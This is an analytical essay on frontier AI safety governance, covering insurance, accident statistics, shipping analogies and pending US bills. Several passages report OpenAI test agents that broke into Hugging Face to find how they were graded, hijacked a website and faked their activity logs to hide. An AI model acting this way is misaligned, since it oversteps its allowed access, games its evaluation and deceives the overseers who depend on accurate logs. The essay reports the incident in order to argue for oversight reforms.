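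By contrast, some British insurers now state explicitly that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. *Chubb CEO Greenberg* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the head of Chubb, a large insurer, thinks the industry can handle AI liability as it has handled earlier new risks.

Brokers, who arrange insurance for companies, have objected to broad AI exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer argued that it will often be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. For instance, if a van driver following an AI-planned route hits a cyclist, an insurer might claim that AI caused the injury. The argument is a good one, although brokers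 have an interest in making it because they earn money by arranging cover.

Specialist policies are also available. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out if a model becomes much less accurate than it was when the policy began. Another start-up, AIUC, combines insurance with audits of AI agents against AIUC-1, a standard it helped to develop. A company has to show that its product is safe before it gets the cover, much as good insurers required of factories.

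But most companies still have not bought one of these specialist policies, Erin Kenneally says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Her company wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks, so she has a commercial reason to point out the gap.

The exclusions and specialist policies mostly concern deployers, so they affect frontier developers only indirectly. For example, a restaurant that can't insure its chatbot might demand a better model or a warranty. The developers' own cover appears to be small. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books.

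An exclusion can make a company more careful, because it will have to pay for its own accidents. This works only if the company knows about the exclusion, and Lucas and Hinton both report that many companies don't. A blanket exclusion also treats careful and careless companies alike, since the insurer inspects neither and gives the careful company no discount.

### Why is AI hard to insure?

Insurers set prices from past claims, and AI has produced few. Doyle spoke of "very limited claim activity to date". Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for a year and none makes a claim. The true chance of a claim could still be anything up to about 0.3% a year per company. If an average claim would cost $10 million, the right premium could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $30,000. By the time the insurer has more data, many of its customers will be using a new model.

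AI losses may also be correlated, meaning that many happen together because they share a cause. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $1 million.

| | Losses are independent | All losses come from one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | About 100 businesses have a loss every year | Nobody has a loss in 99 years out of 100; in the other year, everybody does |
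| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a very bad year | About $130 million | $10 billion |

Although the average is the same, the insurer in the second case needs about 77 times as much money in reserve to survive a bad year. Holding that much is expensive, so it would have to charge far more, limit its cover or leave the market.

Real businesses use several models and have different safeguards, so their losses would fall between these extremes. But a few developers supply many businesses, and one bad update could reach all of a developer's customers overnight. Doyle said the industry still needed to understand how AI risks add up across customers. A fire insurer can spread its risk by covering buildings in different cities, but covering businesses in different cities won't help an AI insurer if they all use the same model.

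The worst losses may be too large for any insurer to cover. Every policy has a limit, and an insurer has no financial reason to prevent damage above it. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $100 million or $100 billion. Even a good insurer would therefore concentrate on fairly frequent, medium-sized losses and might spend little on preventing a catastrophe. A developer's limited assets weaken its own incentives in much the same way, because it can't pay more than it has.

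### The reinsurer that stopped inspecting

Selling more insurance doesn't necessarily make an industry safer. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* gives the example of a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers) that made more from currency trading than from preventing claims. It collected premiums in many countries and moved the money into slightly more valuable currencies.

The company hired more currency traders and cut the number of property inspectors. The remaining inspectors had too little time to assess each property well, and the company encouraged them to accept overly risky ones, because every new policy brought in more money to trade. Claims rose, but the trading profits more than covered them. The reinsurer did well, while the public suffered more fires and explosions. Perrow called this the "socialization of risk".

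American insurers that exclude AI do the opposite and turn risks away, but the result for safety is similar because in both cases nobody inspects the company that might cause the accident. The reinsurer's mistake could become more likely as AI insurance grows. Insurers competing for a new and profitable market may accept customers without much checking, especially before the first large claim.

To know whether insurers are making AI safer, we would need to know whether they test their customers' systems, charge careless companies more, and refuse to cover the worst ones, not just how many policies they sell.

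## Is frontier AI already an error-avoiding industry?

There is a good case that developers are avoiding serious errors despite thin regulation, patchy reporting and cautious insurers. If they are, those conditions matter less.

### The case that it is

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. A month later, Alphabet said its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land. Yet in the four years since ChatGPT came out, no known accident with an AI model has killed hundreds of people. Courts have not yet decided how far chatbots caused the deaths described in lawsuits. Nobody was hurt in the July break-in, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models.

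Developers also test models before release and let some outsiders do the same. Britain's AI Security Institute has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023, building harder tests as the models improve. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, more than two years before California required one. Critics can check a company's conduct against its published framework, and a watchdog has accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. Developers can loosen their frameworks, and some have reserved the right to do so if a rival is careless, but Perrow describes nothing comparable to these frameworks in shipping.

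AI developers can correct flaws very quickly. OpenAI fixed the flaw in its ChatGPT agent within one business day of hearing about it, while the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. The grounding lasted longer partly because someone outside Boeing had to check the repair.

The best argument that frontier AI is already an error-avoiding industry is commercial. Airlines avoid crashes partly because their profits depend on it, and AI developers have a similar reason to build models that follow instructions. An agent that ignores its instructions is dangerous and hard to sell. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They also say that alignment, the training that makes models behave as people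 intend, has reduced harmful answers and made chatbots fit to sell. If they are right, much safety research pays for itself, at least where customers can see the results.

### Did safety cost developers anything?

A company's concern for safety is easier to believe when it gives something up. Anthropic did so in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. The program's partners include Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, which sells competing models (Anthropic, 2026).

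Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, wrote that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, wrote that restricting access was a departure from how companies had released such models before. Anthropic backed Project Glasswing with $100 million in usage credits, which let recipients use a model for free. The credits probably cost the company much less than that, and it may have given up more in lost sales.

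Some people doubted that Mythos was dangerous enough to need this. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes an expert who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't try the model. The AI Security Institute, an outsider that could try it, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos was a step up from earlier models and much better at simulated attacks with many stages. But the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, according to Quinn, writing for the news site Digit.

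Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because the companies in Glasswing were also spending much more to look for them. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking tests, and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, who had helped publicise the danger, put the chance that people had exaggerated it at 50/50.

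These doubts mostly concern how much harm the restriction prevented. Anthropic gave up sales either way, though the publicity from having a model too dangerous to release must have made up for some of them. The company has since kept some control over who can use these skills. In October, it opened three tiers of access for qualified security professionals, where it blocks fewer requests than it does for ordinary customers.

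The Chinese developer Moonshot made a different kind of sacrifice. The Next Web reported in October that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This was a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards but can't easily add knowledge that was left out of its training. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. Kimi K3.1 Pro still became the leading open-weight model.

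Moonshot's approach also takes skills away from people who defend computers. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against this in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, because determined attackers can train their own models while defenders go without. Anthropic gave defenders a head start, which fits their argument better.

### What does "normal technology" mean?

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal, they mean that it is a tool people can keep under control by familiar methods, without a technical breakthrough or drastic laws, and that it will change society over decades. They don't mean that it is trivial, since they call electricity and the internet normal too. Theirs is the most developed case for optimism, and it includes specific predictions about which safeguards will work.

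| Safeguard | How it works | Where it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent gets only the access its task requires | PocketOS's agent could not have deleted a database with a token meant for managing web addresses |
| Reversible actions | People can undo what an agent has done | Railway now lets customers reverse such deletions for 48 hours |
| Monitoring and circuit breakers | Software watches for unusual behaviour and stops the system at a set limit | OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they reached Hugging Face |
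| Auditing | Somebody checks the system before release and at intervals afterwards | A hospital might learn that a model works only on old records |
| Downstream defences | People protect the target instead of restricting the model | An email filter can catch a fraudulent message whoever wrote it |

The PocketOS and Hugging Face accidents came after the essay, and both suggest that its authors chose good safeguards. The authors expect less from training models to refuse dangerous requests, because a model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether it is for advertising or fraud. They also expect little from having a person approve every action, since the person soon approves everything without looking, or a competitor drops the check to save time.

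Slow adoption gives people time to put these safeguards in place. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, using it in products, and the much slower process of organisations coming to depend on it. Factories took nearly 40 years after the first central power station to benefit much from electricity, because they had to reorganise their work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then.

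AI adoption should be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests. In practice it missed two-thirds of cases, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about giving software more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar caution elsewhere. They think an AI system will have to work reliably on less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones, and that a system that takes instructions too literally will fail at that earlier stage.

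Narayanan and Kapoor think competition can also reward caution. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was careful and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit notorious for its lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety contributed to these results. However, their evidence covers only four companies, including Tesla, and it was a regulator that took away Cruise's licence. No American regulator could do that to a frontier developer.

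The essay is more conditional than its reputation suggests. It lists early aviation among the industries where companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. It also treats social media as a failure, because the harm was hard to trace to a product and regulators acted slowly. Chatbots and hiring models have much the same problems. The essay's assessment of pre-release testing is also mixed. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, which its developers evidently had not expected users to have.

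### What have they said since?

The July 2026 break-in is a problem for this view because slow adoption could not have prevented it. The OpenAI agents involved were taking a test, and no customer had adopted them.

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They also admitted underestimating how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking. In their view, known methods would have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI had not used them adequately.

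This is a large concession on whether the industry avoids error. The engineering argument still holds, since the safeguards exist, but the concession weakens the claim that companies' own interests will lead them to use those safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that developers should be liable for what their agents do and that the companies have a "move fast and break things" attitude. They are still cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capability if companies and governments invest enough in it.

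Their broader view has changed less. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly while institutions change slowly. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. In July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that rapidly improves itself. It is fair to state that limit, but it means the framework does not cover the situation that many of the industry's critics fear most.

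### What can four quiet years tell us?

The accident record is the part of the case that most people find convincing, so we should check how much it can prove.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year. If it were 53%, the chance of four years without one would be 0.47⁴, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, four years without a catastrophe rule out only annual chances above about 53%.

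| Annual chance of a catastrophe | Chance of four years without one | Catastrophe-free years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 5% | 4 |
| 25% | 32% | 11 |
| 10% | 66% | 29 |
| 1% | 96% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | About 3,000 |

A risk of 53% a year is implausible, but the record is barely enough to distinguish 10% from 1%, and that difference matters a great deal. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now think the lower one is about 59% likely.

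A billion users provide more evidence than four years alone about how safe a single conversation is. But there will be at least as many conversations next year, so a tiny risk in each one can still add up to a large risk overall. Growth in use makes the four-year record weaker evidence about that overall risk. If use doubled every year, the past four years contain less than two years' worth of use at today's level. If the risk also rises in proportion to use, we can rule out only an annual risk above about 80% at today's level of use.

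### Seventeen releases without a Bhopal

A record without catastrophes can also hide near misses. The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Perrow reports in *Accidents, Normal* that the American government later calculated that the United States had 17 chemical releases with the same catastrophic potential in 20 years. None caused a disaster like Bhopal's, because the other necessary conditions were missing.

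A disaster on that scale needs a great deal of poison, and wind that blows it toward people living close by in houses that let the gas in. Those people must also have no warning and get too little help from the plant. If any one of these conditions is missing, most people may survive. When a chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, the blast wrecked part of the nearby town, but most of the townspeople were out shopping.

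If one in 20 such releases met all the conditions, the United States could expect a disaster like Bhopal about every 24 years. But there would still be a 42% chance (0.95¹⁷) that none of 17 releases caused one, in which case anyone who counted only catastrophes would have thought the industry safe.

Inspectors can make the same mistake. In August 1985, about eight months after Bhopal, about 100 people needed hospital treatment after a similar but smaller gas leak at another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia. Federal inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before the leak. Afterwards they came back, decided it had been an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company.

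The Hugging Face break-in resembles one of the 17 releases. Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The agents happened to be looking for information about how OpenAI was grading them, and the company that held it happened to know a lot about computers. OpenAI had not built in either of these circumstances as a safeguard.

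Perrow's comparison also gives some support to the optimists. He concluded that it is very hard to have a catastrophe because so many things must go wrong together, and this may be true of AI too. If a catastrophe requires five conditions, preventing any one of them is enough to avert it. But some catastrophes are averted by lasting protections, such as a wall around a chemical plant, and others by luck that may not recur, such as everyone in a town having gone shopping. Nobody has a count of near misses for AI like the government's 17, let alone one that separates protection from luck.

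### Does the record carry over to stronger models?

All the calculations above assume that the risk per year or per use stays the same, which is hard to believe of a technology that changes this fast. The chatbots of 2023 could not have broken into Hugging Face, so their good record is little evidence about agents that can. Boeing made this mistake when it relied on MCAS's good record, which came from an earlier design. If we count only the eight months since Anthropic announced Mythos, the absence of a catastrophe cannot rule out an annual chance as high as about 99%.

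Kapoor and Narayanan have a good reply, which they call the continuity hypothesis. It requires only that dangerous behaviour appear while AI systems are still too weak to do much damage, so that people can respond, even if new models behave differently from old ones. They think this happened in 2026. The public learned about the "rogue" agents when the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and reacted fiercely. Better models can also help people find flaws and detect deception, so defences may improve as the danger grows.

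The events fit this account fairly well, but an early warning helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May, two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, the agents tried to hide by faking parts of their activity logs. Investigators caught them, but a more capable model might hide better, and warnings would then become rarer as the danger grew. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether the outcry will change how companies behave.

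### Frequent small errors and rare large ones

A fault that harms one user in 10 million each week would harm about 120 people a week in a product with 1.2 billion users. Some of them will complain, and the developer can then search its records for the same pattern and see within weeks whether a correction worked. Customers who notice the fault may leave, which gives the developer a reason to act quickly. The case that frontier AI already avoids errors is strong for faults of this kind, and it is supported by the improvement in factual reliability and in ChatGPT's answers to suicidal users. The case is weaker for small errors that the victims can't see, such as a hiring model's slight bias, because nobody complains about them.

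If missing safeguards led to a catastrophe about once in 50 years, a developer that never built them would have a 92% chance of avoiding one for four years. If it did, its customers would have nothing to complain about, its engineers would have no failures to study, and its accident record would probably look the same as that of a competitor that had built every safeguard.

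## Which reforms would make frontier AI more error-avoiding?

Customers don't complain about disasters that haven't happened, so the pressure to prevent them has to come from somewhere else. Part of the shipping industry has created such pressure. Oil tankers spill far less than they did when Perrow first wrote, although their owners still compete on price and choose which country's flag to fly.

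### How oil tankers became safer

Shaw, a marine engineer, writes in *What's Behind Human Error?* that the tanker trade got worse before it got better. High oil prices and a recession reduced demand for tankers in the 1970s. Oil companies, which had mostly used their own ships or hired them for long periods, began hiring them for single voyages. On those terms, a careful owner could charge no more than a careless one, so owners cut crews and maintenance. Many companies that kept up their standards went out of business.

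Serious accidents in the 1980s and 1990s led to several reforms:

- After the Exxon Valdez spill, American law and then international rules required new tankers to have double hulls. The second steel skin can keep the oil in if a rock or another ship pierces the first.
- The International Safety Management Code made each shipping company write a safety management system, follow it and submit to audits. The company must also name someone ashore who takes up safety concerns from the crew.
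- Oil companies that charter tankers began to inspect them before hiring them, a practice called vetting, because they worried about their own liability for a spill.

Vetting gave careful owners the commercial advantage they had lacked, because owners who failed an inspection could lose business. Inspectors found crews smoking and welding where they shouldn't, navigating with badly corrected charts and planning their routes poorly. Shaw credits the threat of losing business with much of the early improvement.

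The tanker industry's pollution federation, ITOPF, counted about 25 spills a year of more than 700 tonnes in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s, 3 in the 2000s and 2 in the 2010s. The steepest fall came before double hulls and the Code, so those reforms can't explain the whole decline. Better equipment and a drop in oil shipments by sea probably helped too.

Progress in reducing accidents, as opposed to pollution, stalled. Shaw says that tanker incidents fell until about 2003 and then rose again, probably a little faster than the fleet grew. Oltedal and Engen (2011) note that accidents involving human error seemed to be increasing even though the Code had come fully into force in July 2002.

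Shaw blames paperwork for part of this. Once crews had stopped the obvious bad practices, most of the remaining accidents had little in common, but companies still had to show auditors "continuous improvement", so they wrote more procedures. Much of the work fell on senior officers, who then had less time to train others or look at the ship. Overworked crews cut corners and ticked boxes. This is one engineer's judgement, and nobody has measured how many accidents the paperwork caused. But it suggests that AI regulators should expect the most from basic precautions and be wary of demanding ever more documents.

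### What is before Congress?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious frontier AI bills before Congress as of December 4, 2026. None is law, but each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two further proposals come from Anthropic: a draft bill that *Politico* obtained in October and a plan that Amodei published on November 30. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the plan as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

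| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | The regulator could block it | Stay |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | It could refuse to approve the release | Stay |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block it | Stay |
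| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce would have to persuade a court | Many would fall |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the companies | It could block risky training | Mostly stay |

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, would have overridden some new state laws, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have done the same. The politics have evidently changed since then, but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Without waiting for Congress, the White House's "SI Force" has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, Hashim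 and colleagues report.

### An independent investigation board

An independent accident board would change how the AI industry investigates its failures. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in the 2010s, and the National Transportation Safety Board is the obvious model. An AI board could demand an agent's logs, question managers as well as engineers, and publish what it learned. It would not need the company's permission, whereas METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Hashim and colleagues describe regulators and evaluators in the three bills but no separate accident investigator, so a regulator might end up investigating a model it had approved.

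Leo Tasca's four shipping cases are the best reason to doubt that a board would be enough. In those cases, the same national board that is well regarded in aviation left out facts that would have made shipowners liable. The difference may be partly due to who takes part in the investigations. After an air crash, the board invites the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union to supply experts, and each has reasons to contradict the others. After an AI accident, the developer might be the only party that understands the model. An AI board would therefore need its own engineers, and should give the victim and the deployer a formal role in the investigation.

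American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue and gather their own evidence, but a company has less reason to fear an honest report. States now cite AI developers' published failures in lawsuits, and developers might be more candid under a similar rule.

### Confidential reports of near misses

An AI counterpart to NASA's reporting system would let employees describe near misses to someone other than their employer or a regulator. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urged developers to share more information about incidents, including through joint channels. Congress has so far focused on reports from companies. The SAFE AI Act would make incident reporting mandatory (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Mandatory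 reporting would be useful, but managers would still decide how to describe the failure.

Removing names would not be enough to hide who wrote a report, so the organisation that receives the reports could combine similar cases from several developers and publish the lessons some months later. Developers would learn from each other more slowly, and an urgent warning might still reveal who wrote the report.

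Shaw points out that when shipping companies paid bonuses for low injury figures, crews could earn them by leaving injuries out of the record. Similarly, a regulator that ranked AI developers by how few near misses they reported would reward those that did the least to find them.

### Approval before release

No American law yet requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The MONITOR Act would require it, much as existing laws do for new drugs and aircraft. Hashim thinks this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would also have evaluators test models before a company uses them internally, which matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face were never meant for release.

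How well a requirement like this works depends on who enforces it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one blueprint for such a system, warned that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to" the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It added that with about five frontier developers, the government could do the testing itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors. Private assessors, like a ship registry that earns more by attracting more owners, have an incentive to be lenient. But a public agency can also approve something it does not understand, as happened with the 737 MAX.

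Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make a dangerous model much harder to stop. The government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The developer could pay its own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

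*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would then have to convince a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's opinion. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. The draft also gives the department no power to set standards for evaluators or models. Hashim still prefers the draft to the July version of the FRONTIER Act on security and on the risks of automated AI research.

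Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved, having learned from June's export-control order how suddenly a government can act. But a court can review an order after the government has issued it. The FAA can ground an aircraft at once and defend its decision later, and an AI regulator could do the same. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that after the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

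### Developer liability

Stronger liability would give people harmed by AI more power over developers. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants companies to stay responsible under existing law when they fail to take reasonable care, and says that obeying a new AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. The SAFE AI Act would instead hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That could help a victim such as Hugging Face, which could show what the agents did to its systems but not how carefully OpenAI had set up the test.

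Shipping offers evidence for and against using liability to reduce errors. Fear of liability led oil companies to start vetting tankers. But shipowners can usually limit how much they pay for an accident, and may lose that limit if their own management was at fault. An owner therefore has a financial reason to blame the crew, and Shaw says seafarers may have to "take one for the team". An AI developer could likewise blame a customer's careless instructions, especially if it holds most of the evidence. Courts could discourage this by requiring the developer to produce its logs and show which precautions it took.

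### Compulsory insurance

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance to cover harm that exceeds their assets. In the earlier example, a developer worth $50 billion had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its owners lost money on a $200 million safeguard that halved the risk. Suppose the law made the developer buy another $350 billion of cover at a fair price.

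The premium would be $350 million a year without the safeguard and $175 million with it. The owners would save $175 million in premiums and $25 million in their own expected losses, which is exactly the cost of the safeguard. But the insurer would have to notice the safeguard and lower the premium, and no insurer sells nearly enough cover. The owners would need more than 1,000 times the $300 million in cover that OpenAI reportedly had.

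After the Torrey Canyon spill, a 1969 convention made tanker owners liable for oil pollution, up to a limit, without proof of carelessness. It also required insurance for ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, which helps them get paid, but it is harder to show that the convention prevented spills.

Nuclear power may be a better model for an industry with so few companies. American reactor owners must insure their own plants and contribute to a common fund if an accident at any plant costs more than its insurance covers. This gives each owner a financial reason to care how its competitors run their reactors. A similar fund would give OpenAI and xAI a reason to object to each other's weak safeguards. But the American scheme caps what the industry owes, so the public could still end up paying for the worst accidents.

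### Limits on pace

Production pressure is the hardest problem for one company to solve alone, but limits on pace would also apply to its rivals. Amodei proposes making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. The effect of a wait would depend on how long the next model takes to build.

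| Building time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days (8% longer) | 270 days (50% longer) |
| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 120 days (four times as long) |

The wait would matter most if AI began to speed up its own development, which is the danger Amodei has in mind. The figures overstate the delay, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. A developer might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much stronger".

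The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require some human oversight, which Hashim thinks would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, considers even the best practice Anthropic is setting for others "woefully inadequate".

Biology provides a precedent for a short pause. In 1974, leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Scientists agreed on precautions at a conference the next year, and the American government issued safety guidelines in 1976. But biologists then had much less money at stake than AI developers do now.

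David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, for instance by making compliance too expensive for new competitors. The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic's leaked draft would have removed stronger state laws, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is calling for a slower race while it is in the lead.

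Still, whether a rule serves the industry depends on what it requires and who enforces it. Developers write their own safety standards today, so they would lose influence if the government wrote them. Amodei's waiting period would bind the company with the strongest model first. Organisations with no model to sell also want strict rules. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. The best protection against capture is to keep companies from choosing their own inspectors, which Anthropic's draft wrongly allowed.

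American limits would achieve less if Chinese developers continued at full speed. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

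US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. Neither government announced a limit on the pace of development or a way to verify compliance with one. The incident channel, which Amodei welcomed, may be the most useful result so far, because a developer in one country could learn from a near miss in the other.

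### Which reforms depend on others?

OpenAI noticed irregular behaviour in its agents in May 2026, two months before the agents broke into Hugging Face. We can ask what each reform might have done on its own in those two months.

| Reform on its own | Likely effect before the break-in |
|---|---|
| Investigation board | Little, unless someone told it about the German website that the agents hijacked in May |
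| Near-miss reporting | Outsiders might have heard about the behaviour, but could not have ordered OpenAI to do anything |
| Approval before release | None, because OpenAI did not plan to release the models |
| Liability and insurance | Some reason to tighten the tests, if OpenAI or its insurer expected a large claim |
| Limit on pace | More time to investigate, but no duty to use it |

Several of these reforms together might have worked. An employee could have reported the behaviour, the board could have confirmed the danger, and a regulator could have suspended the tests until OpenAI had contained the agents properly. The reforms need to be combined because reports achieve little unless someone can act on them, and a regulator may not know when to act without them.

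Liability depends on logs, since victims have to show which model harmed them. Insurance depends on liability, because an insurer has nothing to pay if victims can't win in court. Limiting the pace of development requires testers who can tell whether a new model is much stronger than the last. The power to demand a developer's records would support nearly all of these reforms, so it is a good reform to start with.

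### What if some accidents are unavoidable?

Perrow thought that no amount of care would prevent every system accident. He proposed redesigning the technology, using less of it, or giving it up. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power and restricted genetic engineering and some shipping, but he was willing to keep and improve aviation and chemical plants.

The reforms would still be worth having, because most accidents are not system accidents, including, in Perrow's judgement, Bhopal and Chernobyl. If the worst AI accidents are like those two, better incentives could prevent many of them. But more rules and reviewers may not help much against system accidents, and could add to the complexity that causes them.

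Redesign is more promising because it can limit the damage from an accident that nobody foresaw. A double hull helps protect a ship that hits a rock, whether the cause was fatigue, fog or a forgotten steering switch, although Shaw notes that it gives limited protection in a violent collision. A developer could similarly test hacking agents on computers with no connection to the outside world. Using less of the technology might mean running fewer agents at once, or keeping people in charge of AI research, as the SAFE AI Act would allow the government to require.

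Some politicians would consider more drastic measures. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy study ways to oversee such systems, including nationalisation, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains. Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and people would lose the benefits, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

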